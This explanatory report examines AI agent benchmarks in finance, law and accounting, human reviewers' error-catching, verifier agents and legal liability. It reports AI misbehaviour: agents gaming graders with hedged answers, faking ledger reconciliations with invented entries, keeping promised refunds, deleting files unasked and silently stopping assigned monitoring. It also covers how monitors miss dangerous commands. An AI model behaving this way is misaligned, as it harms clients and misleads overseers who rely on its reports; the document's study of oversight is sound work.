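Agents also deleted files without being asked to in 36 of the 30,720 runs (0.12%). GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those runs, about one in every 183 of its own. At that rate, an office that ran the agent 20 times a day could expect a deletion roughly every nine days. Unless the office kept good backups, it could lose a client's records.

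By July 2026 some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The tactic worked because the original criteria checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere. In September Mercor reduced the test to 80 tasks per job, made sure each had a single correct answer, and switched to a grader that rejects hedged answers.

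This is fair to a banker's client, who needs one valuation. But when instructions are unclear, a good assistant would often ask which method the client prefers, and agents in this test have nobody to ask. Mercor put such preferences in emails and other files instead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the communications in only about 15% of runs, even though they were told that useful information might be there.

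On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6% on a single try, and GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, completing 56.3% of tasks correctly on all four tries. By November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% on a single try. Agents have improved a lot since January, though Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that clearer tasks also raised the scores.

Carbon's score of 84.2% on one try doesn't measure how consistently it passes the same task. If it passes task *i* with probability *pᵢ* and each try is independent, the share of tasks it passes four times in a row is the average of *pᵢ*⁴, which is at least 0.842⁴, or about 50%. The share could be anywhere from there to 84%. It would be near 84% if Carbon always failed the same tasks, and near 50% if it were equally likely to fail every task. An employer would much prefer that it always fail the same tasks,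 because staff could learn which ones to do themselves.

Scores also vary by field. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that, before the revision, the best score was 67.9% in law and 55.7% in banking. The gap may exist because many banking tasks require a single figure that depends on a long series of intermediate ones, so an error in any of them makes the answer wrong.

The differences between tests are even larger. The table shows the November scores of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, on four tests that Mercor runs.

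| Test | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 240 | Meet every criterion on banking, consulting and legal tasks | 82.4% |
| APEX-Accounting | 100 | Meet as many criteria as possible on bookkeeping tasks | 71.5% |
| τ³-Banking | 97 | Resolve customers' requests correctly, using about 700 policy documents | 58.1% |
| Harvey LAB | 1,749 | Produce finished legal work, such as memos and marked-up contracts | 27.4% |

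Argon had the highest score of any model on Harvey LAB, and the top model on τ³-Banking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 59.8%. The tests use different grading, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a law firm that looked only at APEX-Agents could easily conclude that Argon was almost ready to work alone, whereas it would probably decide against using Argon for client work if it looked only at Harvey LAB.

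### Questions for a junior analyst

The testing company Vals AI runs a harder test of financial research, called Finance Agent. OpenAI's o3 answered 48.3% of questions correctly on the original version, at an average cost of $3.69 per question, The Decoder reported. By May 2026 the best score had risen to 64.37%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*.

Vals AI then replaced the test with a harder one, *Finance Agent v2*. It has 927 questions of the kind an investment bank might give a second- or third-year analyst, and only the 450 that stay secret count towards the scores. Agents search company filings and the web, and have two hours per question. Three language models grade the answers and give partial credit, but an answer that misses an essential fact or number gets none.

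Gemini 3.5 Flash led in June 2026 with 57.86%, and no model answered more than about 46% of questions perfectly. By late August the best partial-credit score was 60.60%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide by AllMind, which sells research software. The best models scored over 70% on comparing a company's results with forecasts, but only about 23% on building financial models or comparing the prices of past takeovers.

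An expert might dispute some of the lost marks, although the example here is only one question out of hundreds. The question was whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The sample answer was that the company as a whole did not reach the threshold, but that it owed rebates under state and individual plans, including $87.5 million in Missouri. Graders gave it 60 because they wanted a plain statement that Centene owed no rebate. If the Missouri payment was real, many clients would have preferred the longer answer.

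Vals AI's results include no human score for comparison. AllMind reports a human score from another test, Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades complete research reports on a four-point scale. Professional analysts averaged 2.84 and agents averaged 2.31.

### Legal research, with lawyers as a baseline

The hallucination rates of 17–33% that UNC Law Library cites come from a 2024 Stanford study of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates cover much more than invented cases. The findings were an important correction to marketing that had promised hallucination-free tools, but the models behind such products have changed a great deal since.

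Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI products with lawyers on 200 questions about American law. ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were given the questions in July 2025. Lawyers from one American firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

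The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the specialised products both averaged 80%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. The specialised products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of the sources they cited. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

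Graders gave partial credit, and an answer could lose marks for leaving something out, so a score of 80% does not mean that the tools now hallucinate 20% of the time. The test also covered different products from the Stanford study, so it cannot show whether the tools in that study have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all absent. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, so the published products may be better than average.

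Although the lawyers' average was lower, they received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks their short answers often lost marks for incompleteness. A partner can ask for more detail if a correct answer is too thin, but may rely on a wrong answer that is stated confidently. When a firm is deciding what can go to a client without a lawyer reading it first, the share of answers that score zero is probably more useful than the average.

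### One month's accounts

Bookkeeping suits a continuously running agent because it is repetitive and never ends. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that Mercor built with Ramp, which sells accounting and expense software. Each task is set in one of ten fictional companies at the end of a month. The agent might have to match a ledger to the bank statement, or work out which costs belong to the month even though no invoice has arrived.

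In the first results, from July 2026, models did much better on partial credit than on getting whole tasks right. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 2.6% of tasks completely right on all eight tries. No model got more than 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once in eight tries.

The figure of 2.6% is probably too low, because the grader sometimes rejects correct work. In a comparison with human experts, it wrongly rejected 21 of 820 correct points, also 2.6%. Half the tasks have at least ten criteria. If the grader's mistakes were independent, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria would have a 77% chance of passing, and eight flawless answers in a row would have only a 13% chance of all passing. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, which would make the effect smaller.

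Most of the failures that experts examined were errors in reasoning. A model might notice a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. A supervisor who saw in the agent's notes that it had found the problem might reasonably assume that it had also fixed it.

Larger budgets improved scores overall, but within a given budget, agents did worse on the tasks where they used more of it, presumably because those tasks were harder. An employer could therefore have software send a task to a person whenever the agent spends unusually long on it. This rule would not rely on the agent to report that it was unsure, but it would miss mistakes the agent makes quickly.

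By November 2026, the best model met 71.5% of the criteria on a smaller set of 100 tasks. Yet Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still describes the best models as fully completing "only a small share of tasks on the first try". A set of accounts that is 71.5% correct is an unfinished draft, and someone has to find the errors without knowing where they are.

### AccountingBench and a year of closes

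Each company in APEX-Accounting is fixed at one month-end, so a mistake in one task never affects another. In real accounts, each month starts from the previous month's balances. Penrose, a small group of AI researchers in New York, built AccountingBench in 2025 to test models under this condition. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that models had to close the books month after month using a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a human accountant.

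After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, so a one-month test might have persuaded someone to use them. But the errors accumulated, and Penrose found that by the end of the year even the best models' balances were off by more than 15%. Some other models did not complete a single month.

Suppose an agent records a supplier's bill for $5,000 twice in January. The company's recorded debts are then $5,000 too high in January and every later month until someone removes the duplicate. If the agent makes one such mistake a month and never finds any, the recorded debts are $60,000 too high by December, even though its error rate stayed the same. The false balance can also lead to new mistakes, such as the agent seeing $5,000 outstanding in March and paying the supplier again.

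Accountants check for such errors by reconciling their records, for instance by comparing the cash in the ledger with the bank's figure. AccountingBench also required these checks, but when the totals did not match, the models sometimes faked a match by finding an unrelated transaction of about the right size or inventing an entry.

Suppose the agent overlooks a customer's payment of $1,240. The ledger then shows $1,240 less cash than the bank statement. If the agent adds $1,240 of "miscellaneous income", the totals match and the check passes. But the customer still appears to owe the money and may get a demand for it. A failed check would have been better for the company, because an accountant would have known to look for the error.

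Nobody reviewed the models' work between months, so the test shows what can happen without human review. An accountant who opened the invented entry would find no invoice behind it. Software could do part of this check by rejecting any entry that isn't linked to a bank record or a document from outside the company. That would stop invented transactions, but not real ones used in the wrong place.

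AccountingBench covers one company and models from 2025, so its figures are weak evidence of a current model's error rate. Current models may well drift more slowly, but APEX-Accounting, which has tested them, can't show whether they do because it covers no more than one month of any company's books.

### A simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, made by the start-up Andon Labs, also tests whether an agent can do a simple job for a long time. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices, collecting the cash and paying a small daily fee. In the original 2025 version, it started with $500 and was scored on its net worth at the end.

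In a test of running a vending machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But even the best models failed badly in some runs. An agent might assume that an order had arrived before it had, find nothing to put in the machine, and never return to running the business. In one run, the agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. An average over several runs hides these failures, which matter to an owner with one vending machine because they get only one run.

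Newer models have earned much more. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on the second version, which lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs found that the model had promised refunds to customers and then kept the money. The score counts unpaid refunds as profit, even though a regulator would treat them as a breach. A bank that judged its agent mainly on costs or revenue could reward the same behaviour without noticing.

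### Half the time and four times out of five

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

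A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be very far apart. In December 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. To raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, an employer would have to give the model tasks less than a tenth as long. Even a 20% failure rate is too high for paying suppliers or filing claims, and errors compound over a long series of tasks.

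METR's time horizon refers to the difficulty of a single task, not how long an agent can run. An agent that checks a website every minute for 12 hours performs 720 very short tasks.

METR warned that it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit on Opus 4.5's ability. Its 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The shortage matters more for stronger models, because a model that passes nearly every task could have a horizon slightly longer than the longest task or many times longer. The shortage also makes success rates like 99% almost impossible to measure, because measuring them requires many flawless tasks.

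### The monitor that stopped after 15 minutes

An agent can also fail by stopping a task it was asked to continue. On 8 September 2026, Paul reported for Reuters on internal posts by Meta employees testing Muse, the company's always-on assistant. One employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes turned off monitoring "for no apparent reason". Meta did not comment on the incident.

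Fifteen minutes is about 1% of a day. If the employee testing the agent had not checked, the lack of a message would have looked like a lack of tickets. The employee was the only person who stood to miss out on tickets and the only one able to notice the fault in time. In a newsroom, law firm or bank, the agent might be watching for a court judgment, a filing deadline or a suspicious payment.

Meta did have a safeguard, a separate agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and can make it ask for permission. But monitoring planned actions can't catch an action that the agent never plans. For that, a company needs a timer outside the agent that alerts a person when the agent doesn't record a check on time. Engineers have long used such timers for ordinary software. Each record should include something the agent could only have got from the page, such as the page's latest timestamp, because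 otherwise an agent that has stopped checking the page could keep reporting that all is well.

This is one employee's account of a product that Meta was still improving, so it gives no failure rate. Later reports describe the opposite problem. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, one employee's regular message about tides and fishing weather arrived in November with two bank balances added. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances belonged to somebody else. Meta called such cases isolated and said many were hallucinations it had already fixed. The person who receives such a message can't tell whether the balance is invented or leaked, which would be more serious.

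### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores improve on APEX-Agents and two similar tests. But they note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that agents could do a whole job. Much of a professional's work is finding out what the task is. Mercor (2026) acknowledges that APEX-Accounting does not test how agents respond when they need clarification.

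Real data also change while the agent is working. A supplier may send a corrected invoice an hour after the agent enters the original, or a court may overturn a ruling that a draft relies on. Most tests keep their files fixed so that every model gets the same task. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't penalize an agent that never rechecks a document.

Most of these tests also don't include anyone who wants the agent to fail. APEX-Accounting includes contradictions planted in the companies' files, which are a good test of whether an agent notices honest mistakes. But a criminal would adapt, for example by sending a better forged invoice after the first one failed. Even strangers with no special skill got Lobstar Wilde to give away its tokens.

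Perhaps the largest gap in these tests is that they don't measure the cost of each error. APEX-Accounting gives every criterion the same weight, so a rounding error and a missing million can lower an agent's score by the same amount. For example, if one agent fails 10% of 1,000 tasks and each failure costs £50 to put right, its errors cost £5,000. If another fails only 2%, but a tenth of its failures send £80,000 to the wrong account and the rest cost £50 each, its errors cost about £161,000, yet it would rank far higher on a leaderboard. Finance Agent v2 does better by giving no credit when an essential fact is wrong, though it still doesn't measure what that fact would be worth to a particular client.

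A firm can fill some of these gaps by running an agent alongside its staff for several months without letting any of the agent's work take effect. The agent would face the firm's own unclear requests and changing records, and the firm could estimate the cost of each difference between the agent's work and the staff's. The staff would make mistakes too, so someone would have to investigate each difference before blaming the agent. But the firm would learn little about fraud, since criminals have no reason to attack an agent that can't move money.

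## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Firms that use an agent's work usually ask someone to check it for the errors that testing showed would remain. In studies, the share of errors that reviewers caught ranged from about one in seven to most. The reviewers were mainly doctors and programmers, so these figures are only a rough guide to what an editor, a lawyer or a payments clerk would catch.

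### Doctors and newsroom staff

The closest study to the task of checking a letter before it goes out tested 20 primary care doctors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how, in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave each doctor 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers looked at whether the doctors' edits removed the errors before "sending". epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range runs across the four errors, as seems likely, only 25–35% of the doctors caught each one. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics.

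Cardiologists did better in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that would leave out any they missed. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that they usually spotted the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall with the model's help. They could also question AMIE about a doubtful claim, and it would then correct itself, whereas the primary care doctors could only edit a finished draft.

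Human review can remove most errors when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who find a serious mistake in most drafts have good reason to keep looking. Omissions are hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

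*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a study in a newsroom where staff used an AI tool to turn articles into short videos. The finished videos contained 15 major errors, and an editor attributed 11 of them to the AI. The staff had accepted and filmed those errors. These figures cover only errors that survived the staff's own review, so they don't show what share the staff caught. But the editor caught all 15, which suggests that a second reader who did not work with the tool can help.

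### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias errors into errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A lawyer who files a citation that an AI invented makes the first kind of error, and an analyst who ignores a strange payment because the fraud agent did not flag it makes the second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow bad advice because they overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own.

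The clearest measurement comes from a study of radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 of them rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could evidently read mammograms, so most of the drop came from the wrong suggestions. However, the researchers invented the suggestions, and users would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

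Wrong advice can therefore leave people less accurate than no advice, but a firm may still gain from using AI. Suppose a clerk working alone is right 80% of the time, rising to 95% with correct advice and falling to 30% with wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clerk will be right 88.5% of the time. The firm makes fewer errors overall, even though the clerk does much worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. Using the AI would increase errors only if it were right less than about 77% of the time.

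*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing a system's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Employers would probably do better to put the original invoice or judgment next to the agent's draft, so that reviewers can check it in seconds, than to ask the agent to explain its answer.

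Training in the subject seems to help. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had 91% lower odds of showing automation bias, according to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. For example, if half of the less trained residents followed bad advice, about 8% of the more trained ones would. The sample was small, and the residents read written case descriptions instead of images. In Dratsch's study, even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

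General warnings have a poor record. The Pinsent Masons associate, for example, ignored several. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of a system's performance. A notice that an agent misreads the due date on 1 invoice in 40 would do this better than a notice that AI can make mistakes, because the clerk would know to check the due date. The evidence on time pressure is mostly indirect. The newsroom study suggests that people on a deadline may skim AI text and accept it, but it did not compare staff with more and less time.

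### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on how people approve an agent's actions, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

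Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also risked less than a programmer working on her own company's database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

When errors are rare, reviewers learn from experience to stop looking for them. If 1% of items are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time and may never hear about the errors. If she spends three minutes checking each item, there is on average one error to find every five hours. At an error rate of 30%, there would be one every ten minutes.

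When AI errors are rare, a larger share of a reviewer's suspicions turn out to be wrong. Similarly, because fraud is rare, most of the payments that a bank's fraud-detection agent stops can be legitimate. Colleagues who have to answer the reviewer's queries may well tell her to raise fewer, and she would then miss more errors.

### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, whose earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading. The experiment supports that interpretation, but the approval rate alone does not. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, so a user who approves 97% refuses more than necessary.

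The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger task. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, and they may concentrate on decisions that affect all the later work. Plans are also a matter of taste, unlike requests to list the files in a folder.

Usage data from earlier in the year suggest that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) to around 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

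To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an employer has to plant some, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers stop. This is fairly cheap as long as the software changes only what the reviewer sees, so approving a planted payment doesn't send money. Wei You Pan writes in The Business Times that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if staff rarely intervene.

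### Checking a sample

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a random sample of *n* contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Sample size | 0.1% of outputs wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A manager who reads 50 outputs and finds no errors has little evidence against an error rate of 1%, because at that rate she would find none 61% of the time. She does have fairly good evidence against a rate of 5%. Finding no errors in 300 outputs would give her similarly good evidence against 1%. As a rule of thumb, a sample of *n* outputs with no errors rules out error rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

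This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If she notices only 30% of them, like the primary care doctors, and 1% of outputs contain errors, she has only a 59% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. She would need to check about 1,000 outputs to raise that chance to 95%. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would then be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.3%. Sampling therefore works best when the firm uses the time it saves to check each sampled output thoroughly against the original documents.

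The sample must also be random, and the firm needs a new one whenever the agent changes. A simple random sample can miss an error that affects one client's batch of 200 letters among 20,000, so a firm should take some items from every large batch. It should also sample large payments more heavily than small ones, because a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 payments will rarely appear in a sample of 300 and, if it affects a large payment, may cost more than all the other mistakes combined.

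Checks before launch can also miss errors. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a VentureBeat survey, reports that 49% of 108 companies had seen an AI agent or feature pass their tests and then cause a problem that customers noticed. This is weak evidence because the summary omits how VentureBeat chose the companies, and because a company with 40 AI features has far more chances of a visible failure than a company with one. The survey results can't be used to calculate an error rate for the features or their outputs.

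### When two models make the same mistake

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated verifier agent blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

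Adding the human testers to the check would have stopped only 6 more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, since the testers caught only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those the check caught.

Shared blind spots also make the remaining errors hard to count. When two reviewers check the same items independently, an auditor can estimate the total number of errors by multiplying their counts and dividing by the number that both found. For this experiment, the method gives a total of 978 dangerous commands (937 × 143 ÷ 137), which would mean that 35 got past both reviewers, but 110 actually did.

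Two language models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A firm that buys the two best models so that one can check the other may therefore miss errors that both models make.

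Suppose an agent answers 10,000 questions and gets 5% wrong. A verifier with the same error rate answers each question itself and blocks the agent's answer if the two differ.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's wrong answers | 500 | 500 |
| Verifier is wrong on the same question | 25 | 250 |
| Verifier gives the same wrong answer, so the error escapes | About 8 | 150 |
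| Share of all answers on which the two agree | 90% | 94% |

The first column assumes that wrong answers match a third of the time, and the second assumes 60%, as in the study. The figure of 250 is invented. With shared errors, 18 times as many mistakes go undetected, yet the two systems agree more often. A manager who judged the verifier by how often it agrees with the agent would prefer the worse arrangement.

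Taking the majority answer from many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Weak models in the group explain part of the gap, but if the models' errors had been independent, 15 models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have produced a correct majority roughly 98% of the time.

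At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so disagreement between models could still be a useful way to flag questions for human review. With all 15 models, however, people would have to check about two-thirds of the questions. Using two or three models would flag fewer questions but also reveal fewer errors.

Different AI systems find different errors when they check a text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the reviewers found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, and if the reviewers together raised hundreds, a person would need a long time to sort through them.

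A firm can test two models for shared mistakes before pairing them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this by asking each model every question five times, since answers vary between runs, and counting how often the two give the same wrong answer. A law firm could run the same test on its own past questions.

The verifier's design also matters. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The most useful addition to three AI reviews, such as Feldman claimed to have run in *Flycatcher*, or to a chain of verifiers like Redazione Zero's, would be a step that checks an outside record, because a database of judgments does not contain a language model's misconceptions.

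### What review costs

Doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would need to write their own, according to a study that used 146,000 patient-doctor conversations to assess such drafts, reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had many unneeded drafts to look at.

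McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* says that charges for using the model "frequently" make up 20–25% of the variable costs of a banking agent doing customer service, and that human oversight accounts for 70–75%. The report is vaguer than The Business Times suggested. It names no bank and gives no method, so the figures are better read as a consultancy's estimate of what is typical than as a measurement of one service. They exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

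Oversight's share of an agent's running cost depends on the model's price as well as the amount of review, so a high share does not mean that a bank reviews too much. Suppose staff check 15% of runs, at five minutes each and £40 an hour. Review then costs an average of 50p per run. If the model costs 17p per run, oversight makes up 75% of the total. If the model's price halves, that share rises to about 85%, although the bank spends no more on review. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of runs when banks take on new customers, and still estimates that the cost per customer could fall from $50–150 to $10–30.

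It is more useful to compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. At the same pay, checking one output costs £3.33. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, each check prevents 0.006 errors on average, so reviewing everything saves money only if the average error costs more than about £555. That is plausible for payments to new suppliers but not for reminders about office supplies, which supports the FSB's advice to match oversight to importance and risk.

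### Four arrangements compared

The table applies these figures to an agent that produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 100 are wrong. It assumes that a person needs five minutes to check each output and catches 60% of errors. It also assumes that a verifier agent catches 80% of errors and wrongly blocks 0.4% of correct outputs, and that a fixed limit in ordinary code stops 20 errors and 30 correct outputs. Staff check everything that the software blocks.

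| Arrangement | Errors stopped | Staff time per month | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 60 | 833 hours | Plausible errors, omissions, and anything late in a long session |
| Random sample of 300 | About 2 | 25 hours | Nearly every error outside the sample |
| Verifier agent | 80 | 10 hours | Errors that the two models share |
| Fixed limits | 20 | 4 hours | Anything that no rule describes |

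Having people review every output would take about five full-time employees and still miss 40 errors. The verifier looks far better here, but its 80% figure is an assumption that a firm would have to test on its own work. Fixed limits stop the fewest errors of the three systems that check every output, but they are the only one that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

The arrangements work better together. If the fixed limits run first and the verifier catches 80% of the remaining errors, they stop 84 of the 100 errors, and with a random sample of 300 outputs the staff time comes to about 38 hours. That sample would be too small to measure the result, because only about 16 errors would be left among more than 9,800 outputs, and the sample would include at least one of them less than 40% of the time. The firm would learn more by planting 50 known errors among the agent's outputs each month,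 including some omissions, and counting how many get past each check.

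## Who is legally answerable when no human approved the act

When a lawyer signs a brief full of invented cases, the court can easily identify whom to punish, but nobody signs for what an agent does overnight. The victim cannot sue the agent, because the law does not treat software as a person that can own money or pay damages, so they have to find a person or company behind it. The type of claim determines whom they can sue and how much it matters that nobody saw the output.

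| Claim | Who can be sued | What the claimant must prove | If nobody saw the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever the agent acted for | An agreement and a breach of it | Usually makes no difference |
| Negligence | The company that used the agent, its developer, or a professional who relied on it | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting harm | The dispute shifts from the reviewer's care to how people designed, tested and deployed the agent |
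| Defamation | Anyone who published the statement | A damaging statement about the claimant that reached someone else and, in the US, fault | Little help to an English publisher, but an American claimant may struggle to prove what the publisher knew |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, sometimes the importer or seller | A defect, and injury or damage that it caused | Makes little difference, since carelessness is irrelevant |

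### Contracts that nobody read

American lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. If a company's agent orders 1,000 printers from a supplier's agent, the company can't cancel just because no employee knew about the order.

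The model law's section on errors mainly protects people who deal with somebody else's software. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel if the seller's system gave her no chance to correct the number, provided she reports the mistake promptly and returns the goods. A company whose own agent orders 100 printers instead of 10 has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is narrow.

Singapore's Court of Appeal applied that law to trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, programs traded ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, which benefited the trading firm B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Nobody knew of the trades at the time they happened, so the judges considered what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software. The majority found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and that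 Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. This approach works for software that follows a programmer's pricing rule, but nobody chooses in advance the prices a language model will offer, so a court might have to consider the knowledge of the person who deployed the agent.

A company can also owe money for what its software tells a customer before a sale, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy page ruled this out. No human checked the chatbot's answer, and the airline could have prevented the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with that page.

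The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

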